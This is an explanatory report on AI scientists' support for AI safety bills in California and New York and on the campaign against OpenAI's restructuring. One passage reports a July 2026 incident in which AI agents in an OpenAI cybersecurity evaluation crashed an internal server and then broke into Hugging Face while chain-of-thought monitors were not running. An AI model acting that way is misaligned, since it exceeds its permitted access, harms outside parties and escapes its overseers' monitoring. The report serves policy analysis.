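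Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, told Andrews that it mostly turned companies' existing promises into law, and held them to "even less than what they promised". Supporters of SB 1047 had made the same argument. The AI Alliance, which had opposed SB 1047, also opposed this bill, arguing that developers cannot foresee every harm and that companies would stop offering their best models in New York. In its letter to legislative leaders, the AI Alliance (2025) added that the bill would undermine the state's role as a centre of AI innovation.

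The sponsors relied on the scientists' fame. In *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, a statement on the European Union's voluntary code for AI developers, Gounardes (2025) wrote that "the literal godfathers of AI" had warned about cyberattacks and bioweapons. He was citing their general warning, not their endorsement of his bill. He also cited Bengio's safety report and, without naming it, the report of the California group that Li had co-led. Li and Bengio had disagreed about SB 1047, but the New York senator could cite both in support of a similar bill.

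#### What Hochul changed

In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul sent the bill's sponsors a rewritten text while a pro-AI campaign group was running advertisements against Bores, who was standing for Congress. People who had seen the document told reporters that she had crossed out the original and replaced it with wording almost identical to SB 53. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, one person familiar with the talks said she had removed these provisions:

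- the duty to adopt detailed safety standards that would lower the risk by a reasonable amount
- the ban on releasing a model that is unreasonably risky
- the duty to tell the state about security incidents
- rules that would have reached future foreign models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek

The ban on unreasonably risky models had also been central to SB 1047. The legislatures of two large states had now passed bills containing the ban. Hinton and Bengio supported both bills, but neither governor would accept the ban.

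Hochul signed the act on 19 December, after lawmakers had agreed to approve changes in the new year that would weaken it. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), signing it was partly an act of defiance, because President Trump had warned states eight days earlier not to regulate AI. The sponsors celebrated a win over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

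#### What became law

Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53 uses the same thresholds. Developers that meet them must publish safety protocols for catastrophic risks.

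The sponsors won back some of what Hochul had reportedly removed. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. They must also register with a new state office, help fund it and send it a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The public can report suspected incidents too. New York's law therefore provides more supervision than SB 53, though its main safety duty is nearly the same.

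In September 2026, Hochul appointed the office's first full-time employee and raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Such a requirement would go beyond both SB 53 and her own rewrite of the RAISE Act, and would revive the shutdown rule that Li criticized in 2024.

### The same accident under each bill

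The table includes two versions of SB 813 and of the RAISE Act, because the scientists endorsed the earlier text of each.

| Bill | Duties on developers | Liability | Audits | Scientists' position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Write a safety protocol; be able to shut the model down; take reasonable care; release no unreasonably risky model | State could seek damages and large fines | Compulsory, yearly from 2026 | All four in favour | Vetoed, September 2024 |
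| SB 813, March 2025 | None, unless they volunteer | A certificate defeats most claims for injury and damage | Voluntary, by approved private bodies | All four in favour | McNerney rewrote it |
| SB 813, July 2026 | None | An audit is only evidence in court | Voluntary, to state standards | Not recorded by name | Newsom signed an amended bill, September 2026 |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 15 days | State can seek penalties | None | Hinton and Bengio in favour | Law since September 2025 |
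| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Adopt a safety protocol; disclose incidents; release no unreasonably risky model | State fines up to $10 million, then $30 million | Yearly review by the developer | Hinton and Bengio in favour | Signed December 2025, with changes agreed |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Publish a safety protocol; report incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | State enforcement | Quarterly risk assessments by the developer | They had backed the earlier text | In effect from January 2027 |

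In a variation on the earlier example, a company skips a safety test that its competitors ran, and its $150 million model helps criminals attack a power grid. The damage has to be larger, say $1.2 billion, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act only count property damage above $1 billion, whereas SB 1047 counted a cyberattack as a critical harm once it caused $500 million in damage.

Under SB 1047, the company would have faced the same fine as before, up to $15 million, and damages of perhaps the full $1.2 billion.

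Under the version of SB 813 that the professors endorsed, a factory owner whose machines the power cut ruined would lose a lawsuit against a certified company, even after proving that the company had skipped the test. Under the April 2025 amendments, the same proof would overcome the presumption of care. Under the July 2026 text, the court would weigh the company's audit against the skipped test.

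Under SB 53, if the company had published a promise to run the test, it broke its own plan and the state can seek a penalty. If it had never mentioned the test, it apparently broke nothing, provided it reported the attack in time. The final RAISE Act would probably give a similar result, with three days to report instead of fifteen. The June version of RAISE would have let New York argue that the company should not have released the model at all.

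### Were the scientists consistent?

In 2024 the four professors called mandatory safety tests and liability for negligence "the bare minimum for effective regulation". In 2025 they praised a bill that imposed no requirements and exempted participating companies from liability for negligence. Their 2025 letter does not mention SB 1047, the veto or any change of mind.

#### A contradiction

The two letters do conflict on liability. SB 1047 would have added to the existing duty of care, while SB 813 would have weakened it by giving certified companies, even careless ones, more protection from lawsuits than they would have had with no AI law. Senate staff described SB 1047 as a floor for AI governance and SB 813 as a ceiling. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues had also cited Boeing as a warning against letting an industry regulate itself. SB 813's auditors would have been third parties, but developers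 would have chosen them.

The signers may have endorsed the idea of independent certification without studying the clause on lawsuits, which they described only as "certain legal protections under state law". The mistakes elsewhere in the letter make this more plausible. This excuse is weaker for Lessig than for the three computer scientists, because as a law professor he knows what an affirmative defence does.

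#### Complementary measures

The signers came closest to explaining themselves when they wrote, "Many of us agree that more has to be done". Wanting compulsory rules is compatible with wanting expert bodies to work out what the rules should require. SB 1047, the July version of SB 53 and SB 813 all relied on outside auditors, and these scientists seem to have consistently wanted someone other than the developer to check the developer's work.

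The best evidence for this reading is that Hinton and Bengio went on to support SB 53 in July 2025, as well as the RAISE Act, whose June version was nearly as demanding as SB 1047. They had clearly not given up on compulsory rules. But SB 813's safe harbour still doesn't fit this reading, because certification could complement a duty of care only if the duty survived. The 2026 version of the bill fits much better, since auditors could use its minimum standards to check whether developers obey laws such as SB 53, but nobody could have known in April 2025 that the bill would end up that way.

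#### Political realism

After Newsom vetoed compulsory safety duties, the professors may well have supported SB 53 as a compromise he might sign. Compromise is a poor explanation for their support of SB 813, because they called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet", ranking it above the bill they had supported eight months earlier. SB 813 also faced opposition from both business groups and consumer lawyers, so it was not an easy win.

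In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. If the signers did think that compulsory audits were politically impossible, they were too pessimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Assembly committee's staff analysis of SB 813. In June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which SB 1047 would have regulated, wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". He asked for more than the four professors' "bare minimum" and compared the rules he wanted to those for aircraft.

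Reading the bills as complementary explains most of the scientists' choices, but not the contradiction over liability. Even compatible endorsements could leave lawmakers without guidance. In the summer of 2025, SB 813 and SB 53 were both before the California legislature, and because Hinton and Bengio supported both, a lawmaker could not have learned from their endorsements which was the better way to regulate AI.

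## What did scientists ask the attorneys general to do about OpenAI's restructuring?

In April 2025, Hinton, Russell and Lessig were among 35 people who signed *Not for Private Gain*, a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI was legally a charity that controlled a very large company, and its directors planned to give up that control. *Not for Private Gain* asked the two attorneys general to stop them.

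### From charity to company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They worried that Google would build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) before anyone else and would have to put its shareholders first. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Its articles of incorporation state that its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and they rule out private gain. OpenAI (2024) put its early cash donations at $137 million.

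That was far too little. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build AGI, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit owned everything above it. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

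In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It soon reinstated him, after nearly all of OpenAI's employees had backed him. Investors reportedly disliked the arrangement that let the board dismiss him.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a *public benefit corporation* (PBC). This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The PBC would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, but would no longer be in charge. Within a day or so, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned of "red flags", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

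OpenAI was in a hurry to restructure. It had raised more than $46 billion since October 2024, and investors could reportedly ask for most of it back if the restructuring missed certain deadlines, the first at the end of 2025. These figures come from Garrison Lovely's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* in Obsolete.

### Who signed?

Lovely named three people as the letter's main authors. Page Hedley is a lawyer who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Sunny Gandhi is the political director of Encode AI, and Tyler Whitmer founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Lovely disclosed that he had once done work for Longview Philanthropy, which later employed Hedley, and that he was reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, which funds Encode AI.

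Only three of the 35 signed as AI scientists from outside OpenAI: Hinton, Russell and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face. Ten signers, including Hedley, had worked at OpenAI. They included the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both signed the "right to warn" letter. Eleven were academics in law, economics or business, such as Lessig, the corporate lawyer Lucian Bebchuk and the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The other eleven came mostly from advocacy groups.

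### The two requests and the argument behind them

The signers first asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI answer thirteen questions. They wanted to know, for example, whether any director would receive shares, who would own AGI, and who could take action if the new company did something clearly harmful to humanity. They also asked what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told the Senate that the existing structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

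Second, they asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. They said that stopping it was not enough, because the existing safeguards had not prevented managers from trying to remove those safeguards. They also asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to make sure the board had its own staff and budget.

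The legal argument has four steps.

1. A charity's directors have a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's highest court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. If they do something that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to it, they exceed the charity's legal powers.
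2. OpenAI's purpose is for AGI to go well for humanity, whoever builds it. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said so himself in 2019: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."
3. Control of a leading AI company is the nonprofit's best means of serving that purpose, so giving up control threatens it. A PBC's directors would have to consider shareholders' profits, and only shareholders could sue them for getting the balance wrong.
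4. Money cannot make up for the loss. A charity must spend its gifts on the purpose for which it received them, and no sum would buy back as much influence over AGI. The signers imagined a nuclear safety charity that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

The first two steps are strong, because they rest on a Delaware precedent, the articles of incorporation and the words of OpenAI's president. The other two depend on a judgement about whether the nonprofit could achieve more with control or with money. Lovely, who sympathised with the letter, noted that rivals could overtake OpenAI if it slowed down for safety's sake, so an independent charity with $150 billion that lobbied for binding international rules might do more good than a nonprofit that controlled the company. He did not expect OpenAI's board to propose this. The signers' closest precedent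 for the fourth step was a 2002 Pennsylvania case, which does not bind judges in Delaware or California. The court in that case blocked a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company.

The signers set out what was at stake in a table of six safeguards. In substance, it reads:

| Safeguard | Structure since 2019 | Plan of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
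| Leaders owe the charitable purpose a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| A cap limits investors' profits, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Reportedly no |
| Most of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No, by default |
| OpenAI will "stop and assist" | Yes | Unknown |

The last safeguard comes from the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

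The signers also criticised OpenAI for reportedly cutting back its safety testing and for not giving its safety team the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised. But the nonprofit was in control at the time, so a defender of the restructuring could cite these failings as proof that nonprofit control achieves little. The signers answered this objection in a footnote, saying that the remedy for a broken duty is to enforce it. That is sound law, but it helps only if an attorney general is willing to enforce the duty.

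### What did the scientists' names add?

Hinton, Russell and Mitchell could vouch for a factual assumption behind the third and fourth steps, that AGI is possible and that it matters a great deal who controls it. They had no special knowledge of charity law.

Even here the authors hardly needed the scientists' opinions, because they could quote OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In 2019 he said that a successful OpenAI might capture "all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". OpenAI could not dismiss these statements as easily as it could dismiss Hinton's opinion as one scientist's guess.

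Hinton's signature was more useful for showing that the objections did not come from a competitor. Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, was suing OpenAI and had asked California for permission to sue in the state's name. The attorney general's office refused that month, citing his apparent personal and financial interest in OpenAI's assets. In a statement published with the letter, Hinton wrote of OpenAI, "I would like them to execute that mission instead of enriching their investors," and said he was glad of an effort that did not involve Musk.

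The scientists also brought publicity. Lovely put "Nobel Laureates" in his headline and named Hinton first, but Hart's Nobel was the most relevant of the three. He won it for work on contracts, including the question of who should have the power to decide when a situation arises that the contract doesn't cover, which fairly describes the dispute over AGI. Hart called the proposed change "dangerous" and said people should resist it.

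### OpenAI's case for changing

OpenAI argued that it could not pursue its mission without far more money. Its fullest defence was *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. They were answering a separate petition that a coalition of more than 50 leaders of Californian nonprofits sent on 9 April, but many of the lawyers' points apply to both campaigns.

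They wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025, and Meta up to $65 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and those who did invest had required it to change its structure soon. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI would end up with companies that have no charitable mission.

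*Not for Private Gain* had already answered much of this. It said OpenAI's structure was bound to put it at some disadvantage, because its founders had designed it to resist commercial pressure. It added that the argument from competition assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI gets to AGI before its rivals. In the letter's view, the main thing that could make OpenAI preferable was its legal duty to the public, which it wanted to give up. If the worry was China, the letter said, OpenAI could help another American company.

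Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago economist who signed the letter, doubted that the structure hampered fundraising. Investors could still earn up to 100 times what they put in, and Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI's October 2024 funding round attracted more money than it needed. OpenAI's account may still be true, since a round can fill even if many investors stay away. But investors' complaint was about unfamiliar shares and capped profits, and the signers pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why simpler shares required the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI soon dropped the caps while formally keeping the nonprofit in control, which supported their point.

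OpenAI also argued that the restructuring would create one of the best-resourced charities in history, and its lawyers named beneficiaries such as schools, local journalism and scientific research. The signers replied that the nonprofit would only be exchanging the economic interest it already had for shares, with no payment for giving up control. They added that helping schools was not the nonprofit's specific purpose.

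The lawyers also tried to link the critics to OpenAI's rivals. They wrote that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors" and mentioned Musk nearly twenty times, by Lovely's count in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The group behind *Not for Private Gain* told Lovely that no signer worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one. Mitchell works at Hugging Face, which hosts models from OpenAI's rivals, so the first claim is true if hosting those models doesn't count as competing with OpenAI. The accusation also fit Hinton poorly, because he had made a point of distancing himself from Musk.

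### The announcement of 5 May

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the letter became public, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit subsidiary after all. The subsidiary would still become a PBC without profit caps, and the nonprofit would own a large share of it.

The group behind the letter replied on 12 May with a second letter to the attorneys general. None of the AI scientists signed it, and its five signers were mostly lawyers and campaigners. Not for Private Gain (2025) welcomed the announcement as a possible step in the right direction, but judged that by default it would protect none of the first three safeguards. OpenAI had still said nothing about an independent board or the promise to stop and assist, and AGI would still not belong to the nonprofit.

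The letter's main point was that controlling a company's shares gives much less power than controlling its management. If the PBC had to choose between a profitable launch and a safer delay, its directors would have to balance profit against the mission, and might choose the launch. The nonprofit could dismiss them, but the new directors would have the same legal duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit could have ordered the delay. The law would not help much either, since only large shareholders can enforce a Delaware PBC's public benefit, and there was no reported case of one doing so in more than a decade.

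The authors therefore proposed that OpenAI write the priority of the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. They also proposed that OpenAI either give the nonprofit real powers, starting with the power to dismiss directors and executives, or set up an equally independent form of enforcement.

OpenAI's lawyers partly addressed these concerns three days later. They told Bonta that the nonprofit would be able to remove the PBC's directors "at any time, for any reason", and could veto a sale of the company or a change to its mission. But they confirmed that the directors would have to balance three interests, which the authors had objected to. The lawyers also complained that the Californian petitioners had wrongly accused OpenAI of planning to end the nonprofit's control. This was unfair, because the petitioners had written in April, when that was still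 the plan. SoftBank, which had recently invested $30 billion, seemed unworried by the change. Its finance chief said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed".

On 4 August, Hinton, Russell and Lessig joined more than 100 others in signing an open letter with seven questions for OpenAI about its nonprofit mission. The signers' complaint about secrecy was still justified in November, when OpenAI had completed its restructuring but had not published the details of its old profit caps or the document that defines its safety committee's powers.

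### What did the attorneys general obtain?

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, issued a formal statement that she did not object. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. In return each had obtained commitments, which California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out. The most important are these:

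- *Directors.* The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. It must also approve any sale of the company or change to its mission.
- *Safety decisions.* On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- *The safety committee.* The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, does not sit on the PBC's board.
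- *Separate directors.* Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- *Oversight.* The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission.
- *Location.* OpenAI must keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties.

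The last condition suggests that Bonta was considering more than charity law, because a duty to benefit all of humanity gives no reason to prefer California. The memorandum also opens with several paragraphs on the jobs, taxes and office space that OpenAI brings to the state. This does not prove that he settled for less than he could have won.

Not for Private Gain, the group behind the letter, counted twenty concessions. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it concluded that the outcome was still contrary to the charity's mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original plan. Others were harsher, including Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

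### The six safeguards after the restructuring

| Safeguard | Plan of May 2025 | Result in October 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the purpose | No, by default | Yes for safety and security, otherwise no | Weakened |
| Leaders owe the purpose an enforceable duty | No, by default | The nonprofit's directors do, but they control less of the business | Weakened |
| Profit cap, with the rest for the nonprofit | No | No cap; the nonprofit holds 26 per cent and a right to more shares | Lost |
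| Majority-independent board | Unknown | Yes, though the PBC's board decides who is independent | Kept |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No, by default | No | Lost |
| "Stop and assist" | Unknown | The PBC publishes the Charter, but its founding document does not include the promise | Weakened |

The first safeguard's effect depends largely on what counts as a safety and security matter, and OpenAI has not published a definition. The authors regretted that the safeguard did not explicitly cover other conflicts between profit and mission, such as lobbying. If OpenAI opposes another bill like SB 1047, its directors can apparently weigh the cost to shareholders.

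The second safeguard is weaker partly because the same people, apart from Kolter, sat on both boards when the restructuring was completed. If the nonprofit's directors used their power to dismiss the PBC's directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Since the nonprofit owns 26 per cent of the shares, they would need about nine tenths of the remaining votes to do this without its support. Supervision may be closer than before in one respect, because the attorneys general now have regular meetings and a written agreement to enforce.

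Not for Private Gain counted the sixth safeguard as kept. A lawyer in Jennings's office had called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But California's memorandum says only that the PBC will "publish" the Charter, which describes the principles it will use. The old operating agreement was a binding contract that put the Charter's principles ahead of profit. Not for Private Gain acknowledged that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if its certificate of incorporation included it, so it is more accurate to call the safeguard weakened.

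The loss of the profit cap is the hardest to judge, because the nonprofit also gained something. Before the restructuring, it reportedly owned about 2 per cent of the company, plus everything above the caps. Afterwards it held 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, and it will receive an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion with a cap of 100 times that amount, so they could take out at most $1 trillion. If the company ends up worth $500 billion, no investor reaches the cap, and the nonprofit has $130 billion under the new terms, compared with about $10 billion under the old ones. If the company ends up worth $4 trillion, the nonprofit has about $1 trillion under the new terms, compared with about $3 trillion under the old ones, and it still hasn't received the extra shares.

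So the new terms are better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI becomes enormously valuable. The cap was meant for that case, in which AGI puts many people out of work and makes its owners extraordinarily rich. The authors also noted that a reward for growing tenfold within 15 years gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed, even though its safety committee is supposed to be willing to say no.

### How have the conditions worked?

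There is some evidence that the safety committee does say no. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for model delays twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He reported no resistance from the company. His testimony partly answers Weissman, but he did not say why the committee wanted the delays.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test, because it concerned the one area where the nonprofit had kept full authority. According to Not for Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June, but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chain-of-thought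 monitors, which check a model's written reasoning, were not running on these evaluations.

The public does not know whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, its power to halt a release was of little use, since the agents did the damage during testing. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away money. As of early September 2026, the nonprofit also had no chief executive. OpenAI had appointed two new directors since the restructuring, but both sat on the nonprofit and PBC boards. It still needed a second nonprofit-only director by late October, and its first annual report was due at about the same time.

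### Did the letter cause the change?

The attorneys general were already examining OpenAI when they received the letter, so the timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused OpenAI to reverse its plan less than three weeks later. Jennings had begun her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the letter and more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. News outlets reported in January 2025 that Bonta was investigating too, and he later said his investigation had begun about a year and a half before October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes OpenAI's reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Both have an interest in claiming the credit, but OpenAI's account is similar.

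OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general, according to Neowin's *OpenAI will not transition into a for-profit company*. The "civic leaders" were probably not Hinton and Russell, since ten days later OpenAI's lawyers used the same phrase for the Californian nonprofit leaders who had sent the 9 April petition and for people OpenAI had consulted about its charitable work.

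OpenAI was also under other pressures, including Musk's lawsuit. In February 2025, two months before the letter, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for its nonprofit, possibly to fend off Musk's offer to buy it. OpenAI may therefore already have had a version of its May plan before the letter, for reasons unrelated to its mission of benefiting humanity.

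The evidence for the letter's influence is stronger for the final terms. In May the signers had asked for the PBC's certificate of incorporation to put the mission ahead of profit, and the October certificate did so on safety and security. They had also asked for a majority-independent board, a commitment to the Charter and an informed nonprofit board, and the attorneys general obtained some form of each. The attorneys general did not need the letter to think of these terms, because OpenAI had been advertising most of them since 2019. But the signers had listed them with the relevant legal authorities, and it would be odd if nobody in either office had used the list.

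The lawyers would deserve most of the credit for that. Hinton, Russell and Mitchell did not sign the detailed May proposals or the November assessment. The publicity they brought may have mattered to the attorneys general, who are elected in both states. But Jennings and Bonta have not mentioned the scientists in explaining their decisions, and they had been questioning OpenAI for months before any of the three signed a letter about the restructuring.

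## What happened when scientists backed the court case against OpenAI?

In December 2024, four months before they wrote to the attorneys general, Hinton and Russell supported a legal attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Elon Musk, who owned a competing company, had filed the lawsuit.

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million before leaving in 2018. He first sued in February 2024, dropped that case and filed a new one in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission and enriching themselves, and later accused Microsoft of helping them. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to make OpenAI pay back more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. None of the money would have gone to Musk, but the other two remedies would have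 badly damaged OpenAI, his competitor.

In November 2024 Musk also asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, for a preliminary injunction to block the restructuring until the trial.

### What did Encode argue?

Encode AI, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, filed its papers as Encode on 27 December 2024. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supports only the part of Musk's request that concerned the restructuring. Musk's side agreed to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. The plaintiffs included Musk's AI company, xAI, so Encode was siding with one AI developer against another on this point.

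A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether he would suffer harm that money cannot repair without the injunction, which side the decision would hurt more, and what the public interest requires. Encode addressed only the public interest, so a judge could accept its whole argument and still refuse the injunction because Musk's own case was weak.

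The argument has three steps:

1. *The public needs safe AI.* Encode quoted the 2023 extinction statement and noted that Altman had signed it. It added that nobody had to believe in extinction to accept the point, because AI was already causing harms such as bias and disinformation.
2. *The restructuring would make AI less safe.* The directors of the planned public benefit corporation would owe the public no duty under Delaware law. Encode doubted that such a company could keep the promise to "stop and assist" a rival. The nonprofit would also lose an emergency power. In a text message of October 2022, Altman had written that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".
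3. *No price would be high enough.* OpenAI had told investors to think of their money as a kind of donation, since money might not matter much after AGI. If so, Encode argued, no payment could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control.

The third step is convincing only to readers who take OpenAI's predictions literally, as Encode openly did. If AGI turns out to be an ordinary but very profitable technology, control of it can be valued in money.

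Tyler Whitmer, who signed the papers as Encode's lawyer, was later one of the main writers of *Not for Private Gain*. The letter relies on the same Delaware precedent and makes the same points about "stop and assist" and the price of control. By April 2025 the argument had a better audience, because the attorneys general could enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose themselves and had no company competing with it.

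### What did Hinton and Russell say?

Statements from Hinton and Russell appear in a press release from Encode (2024), dated 29 December, but they did not sign the brief. Neither statement mentions Musk.

Hinton said that OpenAI had made safety promises in its charter and received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit. He argued that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field. This argument is about keeping promises and does not depend on his technical expertise.

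Russell's statement was closer to his expertise. He said the nonprofit was giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with it "its own reason for existing". He called it abhorrent that "only" investors' profit-and-loss calculations should decide human existence. That went further than the brief he was supporting, which explained that the new company's directors would have to balance profit against a public benefit. The balance might well favour profit, but the law would not require them to consider only profit.

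According to the press release headline, Hinton supported a brief in favour of an injunction. A day later, Gizmodo ran the headline *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The article was more careful and quoted Hinton's statement almost in full.

The headline exaggerated, since Hinton had not endorsed Musk's demands for money, his wish to remove Altman or his claims about what Altman had promised him. But it had some basis, because an injunction would have been a victory for Musk, and Hinton must have known whose lawsuit it was. Scientists can't expect headline writers to distinguish between supporting part of what a litigant requests and supporting the litigant. This may explain why Hinton said in April that he was glad of an effort that didn't involve Musk.

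Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025 but offered an early trial. The next month Lessig filed a brief for twelve former OpenAI employees. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and that OpenAI's leaders had told staff to treat the charter's commitments as binding. Unlike Hinton and Russell, they had heard these assurances at work. But some had left unhappily, so OpenAI could call them disgruntled. Several had also signed the "right to warn" letter.

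### The trouble with allies

In December 2024 Meta, which like Musk competed with OpenAI, also tried to stop the restructuring by asking California's attorney general to block it. Gold and Delouya report that the trial evidence included texts in which Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed possibly buying OpenAI together. In February 2025 Musk and several for-profit investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets, which suggests that he did not object to someone making money from them.

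A competitor's support does not make an argument wrong, and the argument still has to be examined. But that support counts for less as evidence. Meta and Musk objected to the restructuring as any competitor would, so their objections gave the public no evidence about its merits. Hinton's and Russell's objections were better evidence, provided the public could be sure they were independent of Musk.

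OpenAI's lawyers had compared its nonprofit critics to its competitors, and in 2025 the company sent several of these nonprofits subpoenas, legal demands for documents, as part of its defence against Musk. In October Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home at dinner time. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been campaigning for SB 53 when the subpoena arrived, and Calvin thought OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

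Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had been quick to support Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing Encode. Calvin said that Musk was not funding Encode and that the communications with Musk that OpenAI was looking for didn't exist. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

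Kwon's question about money was fair. Encode had told the court in December 2024 that nobody else had written or paid for its brief, but that statement didn't cover the rest of its budget. Requests for a campaigner's messages to legislators are much harder to justify, because the messages would reveal much about his lobbying for a state bill and very little about Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

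### Russell in the witness box

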